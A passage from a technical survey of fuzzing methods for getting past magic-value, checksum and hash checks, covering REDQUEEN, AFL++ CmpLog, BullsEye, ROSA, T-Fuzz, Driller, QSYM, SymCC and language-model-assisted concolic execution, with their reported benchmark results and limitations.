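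Copying also produced new queue entries faster, at about 42 per minute of fuzzing time across the eight programs combined, compared with 13 for havoc and 5 for the systematic early stages. Havoc was slightly faster on two programs. REDQUEEN does its copying before those other stages, so some of the entries credited to copying may be easy ones that the other stages would have found anyway.

Aschermann and colleagues also counted which guess about the encoding led to each new path in these runs:

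| How the input holds the compared value | Share of paths |
|---|---|
| As a shorter number, which the program pads with zeros | 45.2% |
| As a shorter number, which the program pads with copies of its sign bit | 29.3% |
| As a number of the same length | 16.1% |
| As a block of bytes in memory | 5.2% |
| As text that ends at a zero byte | 2.4% |
| As a number written out in decimal digits | 1.2% |

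Over 90% of the paths came from numbers that the program had at most padded or read in the opposite byte order. REDQUEEN's short list of encodings seems to be enough for most file tools like these, although other software may transform its input more.

REDQUEEN also found 65 new bugs, 55 of them in 16 ordinary programs and libraries and ten in two Linux file system drivers. Sixteen of the bugs received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Earlier fuzzers had already been tested on several of the targets, such as the image tools jhead and ImageMagick. Aschermann and colleagues didn't run other fuzzers for comparison in this test, so it is unclear how many of the bugs needed REDQUEEN's method. A Google system for fuzzing the Linux kernel found one of the bugs at the same time.

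A bug in mruby, a small Ruby interpreter, shows why it helps to fuzz compiled programs directly. When mruby enlarged a string, the new size could overflow and become negative. The source code checked for negative sizes, but the compiler removed the check as unnecessary. A script could then create a string of negative length that spanned all of memory. The bug existed only in optimised builds without a fuzzer's added code, so a fuzzer that compiles its own version could have missed it. Aschermann and colleagues strongly suspect that REDQUEEN produced the 19-digit number needed to trigger the bug by writing a compared value in decimal.

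### Why copying works, and where it fails

For copying to work, one side of the comparison must be the value the fuzzer needs, and the other must be recognisable in the input. Ordinary parsers usually satisfy both conditions, because they check headers and keywords before doing much else with the data. It also makes no difference whether the expected value is a constant in the code or something the program has just calculated, since REDQUEEN reads it at run time. (REDQUEEN uses this to repair checksums as well.)

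Aschermann and colleagues found three situations in their own test programs where the input no longer corresponds to the compared value. PNG files contain compressed data, so a value that the program compares after decompression doesn't appear in the file. Some binutils programs look up a string from the input in a hash table and then work with the integer stored there. REDQUEEN can sometimes supply the string, as it did in `objdump`, but it can't trace a later comparison of the integer back to the input. In the third situation, the input is encoded in base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and REDQUEEN had no rule for decoding it.

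A base64 rule would be easy to add, though REDQUEEN found every listed bug in LAVA-M's base64 program without one, presumably because the planted checks don't depend on decoded data. Compression and hash tables are harder to handle. Aschermann and colleagues expect them to defeat most concolic execution tools too. These tools record the conditions along a program's path as formulas and solve them for a new input. The researchers recommend copying as a fast first step, with slower methods for whatever remains.

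Copying also fails if a program hashes its input and compares the result with a fixed value. The fuzzer can read the expected hash, but the hash of the current input doesn't appear in the input itself, so there are no bytes to replace with the expected hash.

### CmpLog and newer tools

AFL++ includes the copying part of REDQUEEN under the name CmpLog. According to the AFL++ documentation, the tester compiles the program twice, once normally and once with extra code that writes the values at each comparison to shared memory. The fuzzer uses the normal version for most runs and the logging version to collect values. The AFL++ fuzzing guide describes CmpLog as usually better than laf-intel, and as fast and effective if the program doesn't transform the input before comparing it. The AFL++ developers also ask researchers who compare new fuzzers against AFL++ to turn CmpLog on. A new fuzzer that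 beats AFL++ with CmpLog off may only have matched a feature that AFL++ already has.

*Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) traced the early implementation's poor performance mainly to repetitive seeds, in which too many positions match, and to repeatedly trying the same candidate values. Recording which input bytes control which comparison and what the fuzzer had already tried raised coverage on every program tested. The basic technique is still in use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fuzzers for chip designs, names it as AFL++'s mechanism for the simpler cases of input-to-state correspondence.

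BullsEye, which Ralli and Coppa published in August 2026, uses the logged values for more than copying. It is a directed fuzzer, which tries to reach a place in the program that the tester names. Its targets are known or suspected flaws in the firmware of routers, cameras and similar devices. The version of AFL++'s CmpLog for programs without source code didn't support the MIPS processors in many of these devices, so Ralli and Coppa ported it to MIPS.

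Earlier directed fuzzers mostly judge an input by how many branches separate it from the target. That can mislead. One input may be a single branch away but need a 32-byte authentication token, while another is three branches away and needs one flipped bit. BullsEye therefore uses the values from CmpLog to calculate how nearly the input passes each important branch. For a test of whether two numbers are equal, the score *σ* is the share of bits that agree, and BullsEye shortens the distance *d* to

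*d* / (1 + 99*σ*).

For strings, *σ* is the share of characters that match.

Ralli and Coppa tested 40 targets in 32 firmware images, with ten runs of ten hours per target for each fuzzer they built on the same emulator:

| Fuzzer | Targets triggered |
|---|---|
| Standard version with a dictionary | 17 |
| With CmpLog and grammar-based mutation, but undirected | 29 |
| With CmpLog, grammar-based mutation and an earlier directed method | 32 or 35, depending on the method |
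| BullsEye | 40 |

The rise from 17 to 29 can't be credited to CmpLog alone, because the CmpLog version also gained a mutator that keeps web requests well formed. The standard version already had many of the constants, because its dictionary contained readable strings from each program. It was still faster than the CmpLog version on three targets.

The closeness score contributed less than the design suggests. In a smaller test with 15 targets and three runs each, removing it left the average number of runs needed to reach a target unchanged, though one fewer target triggered. Without the score, individual targets needed anywhere from about an eighth as many runs to more than ten times as many, so three runs may have been too few to detect a moderate effect. The formula may also limit the score's effect. A perfect match divides the distance by 100, but two random 32-bit numbers agree in about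 half their bits, which already divides it by 50. For numbers, a perfect match therefore reduces the distance by only twice the factor that a random value does.

BullsEye also prevents later random mutations from destroying a value the fuzzer has copied into the input. It changes each byte of an input once, notes which changes undo a condition the input had met, and protects those bytes from further mutation. Without this protection, BullsEye needed 20% more runs on average to reach its targets. It also uses colorization in a new way, to provoke overflows. It identifies the input bytes that the program copies into a buffer and repeats them until they no longer fit.

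Copying can even find secrets deliberately hidden in a program. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) used AFL++ to look for software backdoors, such as a hard-coded password that lets anyone who knows it log in. Its running example is a version of the Unix tool sudo that accepts the password "let_me_in" from every user. When the program compares a wrong password with the hidden one, the fuzzer can read the hidden one and try it. The set-up used both CmpLog and split comparisons, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

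ROSA looks for backdoors in the requests a program makes to the operating system, because a backdoor doesn't crash the program. It first fuzzes the program for a minute to collect examples of normal behaviour. It then compares each new input with the example that took the most similar path, and reports the input if the two lead to different kinds of request. For instance, a wrong password that starts a command stands out from other wrong passwords. An expert has to check the reports, which average about seven per program.

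ROSA found all 17 backdoors in its benchmark, seven of them real and ten planted for the study. It succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs and took an hour and a half on average. Kokkonis and colleagues excluded the well-known backdoor that an attacker slipped into the compression software xz, because a fuzzer would have to break its cryptography by brute force. To trigger the backdoor, an input must carry a valid digital signature, which the program checks with a public key stored in its code. A fuzzer can read that key, but only someone with the matching private key can produce the signature.

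## Removing the check and repairing the input afterwards

If a fuzzer can't produce the value that a check requires, the tester can disable the check and fuzz the code behind it. This approach, called program transformation, works on magic values, checksums and hashes. But the altered program may crash on inputs that the original would have rejected, so every crash has to be checked against the original program.

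### A build switch for fuzzing

The simplest form of program transformation is a switch in the source code. Developers mark a check so that the compiler leaves it out of versions built for fuzzing. In the libFuzzer documentation, LLVM proposes that all projects name this switch `FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION`, and gives the CRC on every chunk of a PNG file as an example of a check to remove. The switch can also remove randomness. A program that seeds its random numbers from the clock may take different paths on the same input, and a fuzzer would wrongly count these as discoveries.

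Collin (2018) added the switch to the compression library *liblzma*. The library had been rejecting most fuzzed files because the CRC in their headers was wrong, so fuzzing hardly tested the code that decodes headers. A fuzzing build now skips that CRC check, but the tester still has to turn off a separate integrity check with another option.

Many open-source projects get the switch through OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuous fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz's *Setting up a new project* requires projects to build with the compiler flags that the service supplies. The Tor Project's *Clusterfuzz environment flags reused for dependencies* lists the switch among these flags. Tor's build script also passed them to the libraries that Tor uses, such as zlib. A library that supports the switch then drops its own checks, even if the tester meant to fuzz only Tor.

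Developers have to choose carefully which checks to disable. In an example from Trail of Bits' *SUT patching*, a program checks that its configuration contains no zeros and later divides 100 by one of the values. Without the check, the fuzzer can report a division by zero that can't happen in the released program. Trail of Bits' *fuzzing obstacles* advises against skipping a check if doing so would cause too many false alarms.

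### Flayer and TaintScope

A build switch requires source code and a developer who knows which checks block the fuzzer. *Flayer* (Drewry and Ormandy, 2007) removed the need for source code. It traces input data through a running program, which helps the tester see which checks depend on that data, and it can reverse the outcome of the checks the tester chooses.

Completely random inputs became much more effective once Flayer had removed the checks, according to a 2007 paper by two Google researchers. Google had already used Flayer to find several vulnerabilities in software critical to the internet. But the tester still had to list the checks to disable and, after a crash, repair the input by hand.

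Wang, Wei and colleagues (2010) built TaintScope, to their knowledge the first fuzzer designed to deal with checksums. It looks for a branch that depends on many input bytes and goes one way for valid inputs and the other way for corrupted ones. During fuzzing, it forces that branch to go the valid way. It then repairs crashing inputs with symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknown and solves formulas to find it.

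Later researchers disagree about how automatic TaintScope is. Aschermann and colleagues write that it finds the checks by itself, but Peng and colleagues object that it needs one input that passes the check and one that fails, and that this takes considerable manual work.

### How T-Fuzz chooses and disables checks

T-Fuzz, which Peng and colleagues presented in 2018, needs neither source code nor a list of checks. It assumes that any check no input has passed might be worth removing, and works as follows:

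1. Fuzz the program with AFL until AFL stops finding new paths.
2. Trace the inputs AFL has generated, and collect every block and edge that any of them reached.
3. List the edges that no input has taken but that start in a block some input has reached. Each of them belongs to a check that has always gone the same way.
4. Drop the edges that are unlikely to lead to bugs.
5. For each remaining edge, make a copy of the program with that one check reversed, and add the copy to a queue.
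6. Take the next program from the queue and start again at step 1.

Because T-Fuzz also makes copies of the copies, it can eventually get past several checks in a row.

A small program from the paper illustrates step 3. It requires an input that starts with "AB", then calls one function if the third character is a lowercase letter and another if it is a capital. Suppose AFL has produced "123", "A12", "AB_" and "AB{". In the standard character codes, "_" comes after the capitals and before the lowercase letters, and "{" comes just after "z". So "AB_" passes the lower limit for capitals but fails the upper one, and "AB{" does the same for lowercase letters.

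T-Fuzz finds three edges that no input has taken. Two lead to the two functions. The third leads to the error message, which other inputs have already reached, so it leads to no new code. No input has taken it because AFL hasn't yet tried one like "AB1", whose third character comes before "A".

Step 4 is meant to remove candidates like this one. T-Fuzz counts the blocks of code that follow each edge and ignores edges after which the program soon ends. It also ignores checks outside the program or library under test.

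T-Fuzz disables a check in a copy of the program by replacing a conditional jump with its opposite, so that "continue if equal" becomes "continue if not equal". The copy then rejects the correct value, but this hardly matters because the fuzzer almost never produces it. The change leaves every address in the program the same, which makes it easy to compare a run of the copy with a run of the original. It also doesn't slow the program down. Tools that alter a program while it runs, such as Flayer and TaintScope, typically slow it about tenfold, according to Peng and colleagues.

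### Critical and non-critical checks

T-Fuzz does not determine what a check is for. Peng and colleagues distinguish non-critical checks, which only filter out unwanted data, from critical checks, which the program needs to work properly. A magic-value check is usually non-critical, while a length check in a network packet parser is critical.

Removing a critical check can create a bug. In one of the paper's examples, a program stores four secret characters, reads a number from the user, and prints the character at that position if the number is between 0 and 3. With the check reversed, the fuzzer can enter 305,419,896, which the original program would reject, and the modified program crashes because it reads memory that doesn't belong to it.

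It can be hard to tell whether a check is critical or non-critical, but the header and CRC checks in the SECO parser are clearly non-critical because the decompression code uses neither field. A tester who finds a crash in that code with both checks disabled can write the correct header and CRC into the file, and the file will then crash the original program too.

Peng and colleagues also class the check on the keys as non-critical. The known overflow doesn't depend on that check, but the program passes the keys to the decompression function, so some other crash might happen only when a key is repeated. That crash would disappear once the tester corrected the keys.

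### Testing each crash against the original

T-Fuzz passes each crash to its Crash Analyzer, which uses concolic execution to follow the crashing run through the altered copy and record the conditions an input must meet to take the same path through the original. At a reversed check, it records the opposite of the condition that held in the copy. It then adds the immediate cause of the crash, such as the invalid memory address, as a further condition and uses a solver to look for an input that meets them all.

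Another example from the paper is a program that reads two numbers and, if the first equals the magic value 0xdeadbeef, writes to the memory address given by the second. In the copy with the check reversed, the fuzzer causes a crash with 0 and 1. To crash the original program the same way, the first number must be 0xdeadbeef and the second must be 1. The solver can satisfy both conditions, so the bug is real and 0xdeadbeef and 1 reproduce it.

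For the program with the four secret characters, the position would have to be between 0 and 3 and also equal 305,419,896. No number satisfies both conditions, so the Crash Analyzer dismisses the crash.

The method can also dismiss real bugs, because it looks only for the same crash on the same path. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly allowed positions from 0 to 4. Accessing position 4 would then be a real bug, but the Crash Analyzer would still dismiss a crash at position 305,419,896. Peng and colleagues accepted missing some real bugs to avoid giving people false alarms.

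This happened with CROMU_00030, a Cyber Grand Challenge program that simulates a game over a wireless network. The program repeatedly reads a packet, checks its checksum and contents, and adds one to a counter if both are valid. When the counter reaches nine, the program reads up to 25 bytes of a name into a five-byte buffer.

AFL got stuck at the checksum after about an hour, and T-Fuzz made nine copies of the program, each with a different check reversed. The seventh copy, which reversed the test of whether the counter had reached nine, crashed within two minutes of fuzzing. The whole search took about four hours. The Crash Analyzer then dismissed the crash, because on that path the counter was still zero and the original program required at least nine. A person had to recognise that the overflow was real, but that an input for the original program would have to reach it by a different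 path, after nine valid packets.

### T-Fuzz's results

Peng and colleagues ran T-Fuzz, AFL and Driller for 24 hours on each of 296 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge. Driller is a fuzzer that switches to concolic execution when it gets stuck. All three started from the seed "fuzz". AFL also had a dictionary of possible magic values, and Driller had two processor cores per program instead of one. T-Fuzz found bugs in 166 programs, Driller in 121 and AFL in 105. The researchers confirmed T-Fuzz's bugs with the crashing inputs supplied with the programs.

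T-Fuzz found bugs in 45 more programs than Driller did, but Driller found bugs in ten programs where T-Fuzz found none. T-Fuzz must therefore have found bugs in 55 programs that Driller missed, though the paper gives that number as 45, the difference between the totals. In three of the ten, a false crash stopped the altered program before it could reach the real bug. In the other seven, the bug was behind so many checks that T-Fuzz ran out of time working through its altered copies of the program.

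T-Fuzz's lead depends partly on the time limit. Among 63 of the programs, it found bugs in 47 within 24 hours but in only 29 within six hours, the same number that the fuzzer VUzzer had found in six hours.

In a sample of 15 programs, Peng and colleagues found that T-Fuzz raised an average of 2.8 alerts for each true bug before the Crash Analyzer filtered them. A person could check that many by hand. Static analysis tools, which look for bugs without running the program, do much worse. The researchers cite false positive rates of about 90% for these tools on compiled programs.

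The Crash Analyzer removed every false alert in the sample, but it also dismissed the true bug in three of the 15 programs. At that rate, T-Fuzz would have confirmed bugs in about 133 of the 166 programs without human help. This is still more than Driller's 121, though 15 programs are too few for a precise estimate.

On LAVA-M's planted bugs, T-Fuzz ran for five hours per program:

| Program | Listed bugs | Alerts | True bugs among the alerts | Bugs left after the Crash Analyzer |
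|---|---|---|---|---|
| base64 | 44 | 47 | 43 | 40 |
| md5sum | 57 | 55 | 49 | 34 |
| uniq | 28 | 29 | 26 | 23 |
| who | 2,136 | 70 | 63 | 55 |

T-Fuzz raised only 1.1 alerts per true bug, but its Crash Analyzer wrongly discarded 6% to 30% of true bugs, depending on the program.

The worst rate was for md5sum, which calculates MD5 hashes of files. T-Fuzz found 15 bugs there that Steelix had missed because the program compares values calculated from an MD5 hash. The Crash Analyzer dismissed 15 true bugs in md5sum, apparently the same ones, because its solver couldn't handle the hash. T-Fuzz therefore couldn't confirm by itself the bugs that best show the benefit of disabling checks.

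In `who`, T-Fuzz found only 63 of 2,136 bugs because each planted bug has its own check. T-Fuzz made 578 copies of the program, and splitting five hours among them would have given each about 31 seconds. REDQUEEN missed only two of the listed bugs in the same five hours. Making a new program for every magic value is wasteful when the fuzzer could read the value and copy it into the input instead.

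T-Fuzz also found more crashes than AFL in a 24-hour test on four ordinary programs. It produced 11 distinct crashes in pngfix, 124 in the image tool tiffinfo, two in ImageMagick and one in the document converter pdftohtml, while AFL produced 53 in tiffinfo and none in the others. The three crashes in ImageMagick and pdftohtml were new bugs.

Both tools started from 32 random bytes, which especially hurt AFL because it first had to guess the file headers. The programs were also too large for the Crash Analyzer's underlying software, so the researchers inspected the crashes by hand. This took little work for pdftohtml at least, because T-Fuzz raised only one alert, which was a real bug.

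### How REDQUEEN repairs inputs during the search

T-Fuzz removes checks from copies of the program and waits for a crash before it tests anything against the original. By then, the fuzzer may have spent hours on inputs that reached new code only because a critical check was missing. Aschermann and colleagues point out that the number of copies that lead to such dead ends can grow almost without limit. REDQUEEN also disables checks, but it repairs and tests every promising input before adding it to the main queue.

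REDQUEEN looks for comparisons that resemble a checksum test. One of the two values must appear in the input, as a stored checksum would, and neither may be a constant in the program's code. There must also be evidence that the program calculates a value from many input bytes. Colorization, which replaces input data with random bytes, provides this evidence because a calculated checksum changes when the data does.

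REDQUEEN then replaces the comparison with one between a value and itself, which always succeeds. Unlike T-Fuzz's reversed checks, the new comparison accepts both correct and incorrect values. REDQUEEN puts all these changes, usually fewer than five, into one altered program instead of making a separate copy for each.

When an input reaches new code in the altered program, REDQUEEN holds it in a preliminary queue. After finishing the current round of mutations, it repairs each held input by reading the value the program calculated at each disabled check and copying that value into the field where the program expects it. It then runs the repaired input on the unmodified program. If the input still reaches new code, REDQUEEN adds it to the main queue. If REDQUEEN can't repair a check, it discards the input and stops disabling that check.

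Suppose REDQUEEN disables a bounds check by mistake because it looks like a checksum test. An input may then reach code in the altered program that is unreachable in the original, but it fails when REDQUEEN tests it on the original, so it never enters the main queue. The mistake wastes some time but doesn't produce a false bug report. Another fuzzer can use the inputs in the main queue directly, because they are all valid for the original program.

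### Why the inner checksum comes first

Repair becomes harder when one checksum covers another. In an example from the REDQUEEN paper, the input starts with two eight-byte fields. Each must hold the sum of all the bytes after it, so the first sum includes the bytes of the second field. The program reaches a bug if both sums are correct and the rest of the input starts with "RQ".

With both checks disabled, the fuzzer finds "01234567abcdefghRQ". The character codes of "R" and "Q" are 82 and 81, so the second field should hold 163. The codes of "abcdefgh" add up to 804, so for now the first field should hold 804 + 163 = 967.

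If REDQUEEN wrote 967 into the first field and then 163 into the second, the first would be wrong again. Its sum includes the bytes of the second field, which would have changed from "abcdefgh" to a single byte of value 163 followed by seven zeros. The correct sum would now be 163 + 163 = 326. Writing both numbers at once would fail for the same reason. REDQUEEN therefore repairs the second field first, runs the program again to read the new sum, and only then repairs the first:

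| Stage | First field holds | First field should hold | Second field holds | Second field should hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | "01234567" | 967 | "abcdefgh" | 163 |
| After repairing the second field | "01234567" | 326 | 163 | 163 |
| After repairing both fields | 326 | 326 | 163 | 163 |

Changing the first field doesn't affect the second, because the second sum covers only the bytes after it. REDQUEEN then runs the repaired input on the unmodified program, where it triggers the bug.

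REDQUEEN has no advance information about which checksum covers which. Programs usually check the outer checksum first, so REDQUEEN repairs them in reverse order. It also records which comparisons change after each repair. If the first attempt fails, it uses this record to work out an order in which no repair invalidates an earlier one, and tries once more. In the experiments, the reverse order was enough.

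### The PNG experiment

PNG files have nested checksums. A CRC protects each chunk, and the chunk with the compressed image data contains another checksum, Adler-32. Aschermann and colleagues tested REDQUEEN on LodePNG, a small library that reads PNG files. They compared it with kAFL, the fuzzer REDQUEEN is built on, in 15 one-hour runs for each set-up.

Both checksum tests were first removed from the library by hand, so that only magic values blocked the fuzzers. A dictionary of these values greatly increased kAFL's coverage. REDQUEEN reached the same coverage without a dictionary but took slightly longer.

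After they restored the checksum tests, kAFL found very little, with or without the dictionary. REDQUEEN covered as much as before, plus a few more blocks because the code that calculates the checksums was active again. On this library, the automatic method was therefore as effective as a person supplying the right dictionary and removing the right checks. However, LodePNG is an easy case because both checksums are stored in the file in a form that REDQUEEN can recognise and overwrite.

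T-Fuzz wasn't available for Aschermann and colleagues to run, so they compared the 40 Cyber Grand Challenge programs that REDQUEEN crashed with the 29 in which T-Fuzz found bugs in six hours. This isn't a clean comparison, because T-Fuzz's 29 came from a set of 63, while REDQUEEN's first attempt, without the mutations later added for text, crashed only 31 of 54. REDQUEEN still has a lead, but a smaller one than their comparison suggests.

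### When a crash counts as a bug

To show that a crash found with a check disabled is also a bug in the original program, the tester needs an input that makes the original fail with all its checks in place. If the disabled check was a CRC, the tester can usually produce that input easily by recomputing the checksum. No such input exists when the crash happens only because a bounds check was removed.

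Failing to reproduce a crash is weaker evidence than reproducing it, because the repair method may be at fault. T-Fuzz's Crash Analyzer rejected the overflow in CROMU_00030 because it analyzed only one path, and the md5sum bugs because its solver couldn't handle a hash. A crash that can't be reproduced is best treated as unconfirmed unless the tester can show that no valid input could cause the failure.

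Some flaws are real even though the tester can't reproduce them in the original program. Suppose a program continues only if the hash of a password equals a stored value, and the code behind this check has a memory error. T-Fuzz could reverse the check and find the error, but its solver couldn't recover a strong password from the hash. REDQUEEN wouldn't disable the check, because neither of the compared values appears in the input. A tester using T-Fuzz would have a crash in the altered program but no input that crashes the original, even though anyone who knew the password could trigger the error.

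## Solving for the input, and the hash checks that cannot be solved

T-Fuzz uses a solver only after a crash, to find an input that would crash the original program in the same way. A tester can also use a solver earlier, to find an input that passes the check. This can work even where copying fails. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that reads a number *x* and continues only if *x*² is 152,399,025. A fuzzer like REDQUEEN can read 152,399,025 from memory, but the square of the current input doesn't appear in the input, so there is nothing to overwrite. A solver treats the check as an equation and returns 12,345.

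### The SECO checks as formulas

Symbolic execution runs a program with an unknown in place of each input byte. Whenever a branch depends on an unknown, the tool splits the run in two, one for each outcome, and records the condition for each. A constraint solver then looks for input bytes that satisfy all the conditions along a path. It may find some, prove that none exist, or stop without an answer.

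Concolic execution, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", follows only the path that a real input takes. It collects the conditions along that path, reverses one of them, and uses the solver to find an input that meets the reversed condition and all the earlier ones.

Suppose a tester runs a concolic tool on the SECO parser, starting from a file with 1,000 bytes of data, a wrong header, the letter "A" as every key, and a wrong CRC. The parser rejects the header, and the tool records that the first four bytes are not "SECO". Reversing that condition gives four equations with one unknown each, so the solver fills in the letters at once. The new file reaches the second key, which fails because it repeats the first. The solver changes it to another character, then the third key fails, and so on.

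By the end, the formulas require 95 keys in the right range with no two alike, which means checking that the keys differ in each of 4,465 pairs. Solving these formulas takes more work than solving those for the header, but it is not much harder, because every condition compares small numbers that come straight from the file. Listing the characters in order satisfies all the conditions.

The last condition is that the stored CRC equals the CRC of the data. A program typically calculates a CRC by shifting a running value one bit at a time and combining it with a constant whenever a 1 is shifted out. For 1,000 bytes of data, this takes 8,000 steps, each depending on the ones before. If the data bytes are unknowns, the tool has to write all these steps as one formula.

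Peng and colleagues argue that such formulas are too complex for current solvers, so Driller would pass the header and the keys quickly and then fail at the CRC. They didn't run Driller on the SECO parser, but they ran it on CROMU_00030, the wireless game whose packets carry a checksum. Driller got stuck at the checksum and never found the overflow.

Some checksums are easy to solve, however. Chen, Hong and Yu (2026) report in *ConcoLixir* that an ordinary concolic tool covered every line of a function that checks card numbers with the Luhn checksum, a simple weighted sum of the digits.

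### Driller's alternation between fuzzing and solving

Solving is slow even when it works, so Driller leaves most of the search to AFL. Stephens and colleagues think of a program as a set of compartments separated by checks for specific values. AFL is good at exploring a compartment, and the solver is good at opening the door to the next one. Driller alternates between them:

1. Run AFL until a certain number of mutations, which depends on the length of the input, has produced no new edge.
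2. Trace each input that AFL found interesting with a concolic tool called angr. Driller fixes every input byte at its actual value, so the trace follows exactly one path.
3. At each branch, check whether any input has ever gone the other way. If none has, free the input bytes and ask the solver for an input that does.
4. Explore a few blocks of code beyond the new branch, because checks often have several parts.
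5. Give the new inputs to AFL and start again.

One of the test programs builds a model of an electrical circuit from the user's commands. AFL reached only 58 blocks of code before it got stuck, because each command starts with a number that must be 13,980 or 809,110. The solver supplied both numbers, but AFL soon got stuck again. A second round of solving let it reach another 271 blocks. A third produced the constants that stand for particular circuit breakers, which let AFL reach 74 more blocks. AFL then found an input that crashed the program. The search took about two and a quarter hours. Neither AFL nor symbolic execution alone could crash this program.

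Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge. Each program had up to 24 hours and four processor cores for fuzzing, and all the programs shared another 64 cores for concolic execution. Peng and colleagues later compared Driller with T-Fuzz on a larger set of 296 programs.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
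| AFL alone | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

Run separately, AFL and symbolic execution crashed 71 different programs between them. Alternating between the two crashed six more. AFL got stuck on 41 programs. The solver found inputs that got further in 13 of these, nine of which then crashed, and it found nothing new in the other 28.

In the 13 programs where the solver helped, it did so mainly by giving AFL new inputs to mutate. Of all the edges eventually reached, AFL found 28% before it first got stuck. The concolic tool found another 15% directly, and AFL found the remaining 57% by mutating the solver's inputs.

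### Path explosion and missing models

Symbolic execution did so badly alone mainly because of path explosion. Every branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths. Stephens and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reads 100 characters and has a bug that triggers only when exactly 25 of them are "B". A symbolic tool splits at every character, producing 2^100 paths, or about 10^30.

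AFL does better because its edge table records roughly how many times the program found a "B", wherever it was in the input. The table groups these counts into broad ranges, so AFL favors an input for reaching 16 Bs but not for any of the next nine, and it still needs some luck to reach 25. If the program also requires a magic number after the 25 Bs, Driller can take AFL's input, follow its single path, and solve only for the number.

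The SECO parser has this problem too. The length field decides how many bytes go into the CRC, so a purely symbolic tool would have to consider a separate path for each possible length. A concolic tool avoids this by following a file whose length is fixed.

Another difficulty is that programs constantly call the operating system to open files, allocate memory and so on. A symbolic tool usually can't follow these system calls, so it needs a model that describes what each call would return. *QSYM*, a 2018 paper by Yun, Lee and colleagues, found that angr had models for only 22 of the 337 system calls in one version of Linux, and that some of those models were wrong. When a program requested that a file be loaded into memory, for example, angr gave it empty memory. Driller therefore couldn't produce a single new input for the image library libtiff.

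### QSYM and SymCC

Yun and colleagues found that two widely used tools were slow even on runs without path explosion or constraint solving, which researchers had generally blamed for the slowness of concolic execution. The symbolic execution tool KLEE was about 3,000 times slower than running the program normally, and angr was over 321,000 times slower. One program that normally finished in about a millisecond took angr almost eight minutes.

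Much of this time went into translating machine code into a simpler language before interpreting it. The translation angr used produced nearly five times as many instructions. Both tools also processed code in whole blocks, although only about 30% of the instructions in the relevant blocks involved unknown values. QSYM skips the translation and processes only the instructions that involve unknown values. It also lets the program make real system calls instead of using models of them.

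QSYM is also less strict about the conditions it solves. Suppose a program checks whether a byte is a printable character and later, independently, whether it is 127, the first byte of a Linux executable. If the current input has an "A" there, a strict tool records that the byte is printable and then can't make it 127, because 127 isn't printable. In such cases, QSYM drops the earlier conditions and solves only the rest. The resulting input may be wrong, but AFL tests it with one fast run and discards it if so.

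Yun and colleagues report that QSYM achieved better coverage than Driller on 104 of the 126 Cyber Grand Challenge programs and tied on five. QSYM also found 1,368 of the 2,265 listed bugs in LAVA-M, compared with VUzzer's 95, though REDQUEEN later found all but two by copying compared values into the input. The most convincing result is 13 new bugs in eight ordinary programs, including the video tool ffmpeg. QSYM found them on a single workstation, after Google's OSS-Fuzz had tested the same programs on hundreds of servers and missed them.

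In *Symbolic execution with SymCC*, Poeplau and Francillon (2020) had the compiler build condition tracking into the program itself, which requires source code. SymCC was on average 12 times faster than KLEE and 10 times faster than QSYM, and it found two vulnerabilities in the heavily tested image library OpenJPEG.

These gains come mostly from collecting conditions faster. A faster tool produces the formula for a hash sooner, but the solver still has to solve the same formula. QSYM tries to avoid such code. When testing the Unix program `file`, older tools could spend all their time on the conditions for decompressing data, so QSYM leaves out parts of heavy computations and tries to make progress elsewhere in the program.

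### Language models in place of the solver

Since 2025, several groups have used language models where solvers or hand-written models fail. ConcoLixir keeps an ordinary solver and calls a language model before the search starts, when the solver fails, and when coverage stops growing. It gives the model the source code and the lines not yet covered, and the model suggests complete inputs without having to solve the formula. ConcoLixir runs each suggestion, and if one reaches new code, the solver continues from there.

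Chen and colleagues measured the average share of lines covered in three groups of Python functions:

| Functions | Solver alone | Model's first suggestions alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 written for the study | 84.6% | 81.7% | 93.2% |
| 22 from six real libraries | 57.0% | 61.9% | 72.2% |
| 75 chosen automatically from two packages | 61.7% | 77.3% | 78.7% |

In the last group, almost all of the gain comes from the model's first suggestions. The difference in the first group isn't statistically significant, and the suggestions sometimes reduced coverage. In a function that checks access permissions, the solver alone covered every line, but the full system covered only 77% because it used part of its budget on the model's inputs. The model was a small one from 2024 (all 1,190 runs cost $1.63 in total), so a current model would probably do better.

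The model helped most with text formats. On a function that looks for phone numbers, dates and similar patterns, coverage rose from 32% to 100%. The study's "Hash/Encoding" category contains no cryptographic hashes, only the Luhn checksum, which the solver had already managed, and base64, which anyone can decode.

*Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a larger role. Its agents describe a path's conditions partly in plain language and reason about them directly, which also removes the need for hand-written models of the operating system. On 12 real programs, the paper reports coverage 115% to 233% higher than with conventional tools such as KLEE. The system takes much more computation, and according to Chen and colleagues, it runs for 48 hours per program.

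In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) use an existing tool, CrossHair, to solve for inputs, and have an agent write the model of the environment that CrossHair lacks. They tested 11 Python web applications whose code constantly queries a database that CrossHair can't follow. CrossHair could run only 4.5% of 5,406 functions on its own, but 81% with the agent's model of the database.

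The invented database sometimes returned records that the real one could never contain, much as T-Fuzz's altered programs accept inputs that the original would reject. Most of CrossHair's alarms were therefore false. Granberry and colleagues had another agent review them and then tested each remaining bug on the unmodified application. This left 1,050 bugs. CrossHair had found 221 of them, and the agent that prepared the code had noticed the rest while doing so. When the same language model only read the code, it found 1,824 bugs but missed 312 of the 1,050, including about a third of CrossHair's.

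A language model can also help without working on the conditions themselves. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system for finding vulnerabilities, uses a model to rewrite a recent input whenever the fuzzer has found nothing new for two minutes. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) presents G²FUZZ, which uses a model to write small programs that produce valid files. *SeedAIchemy* (Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write search queries for real files on the internet.

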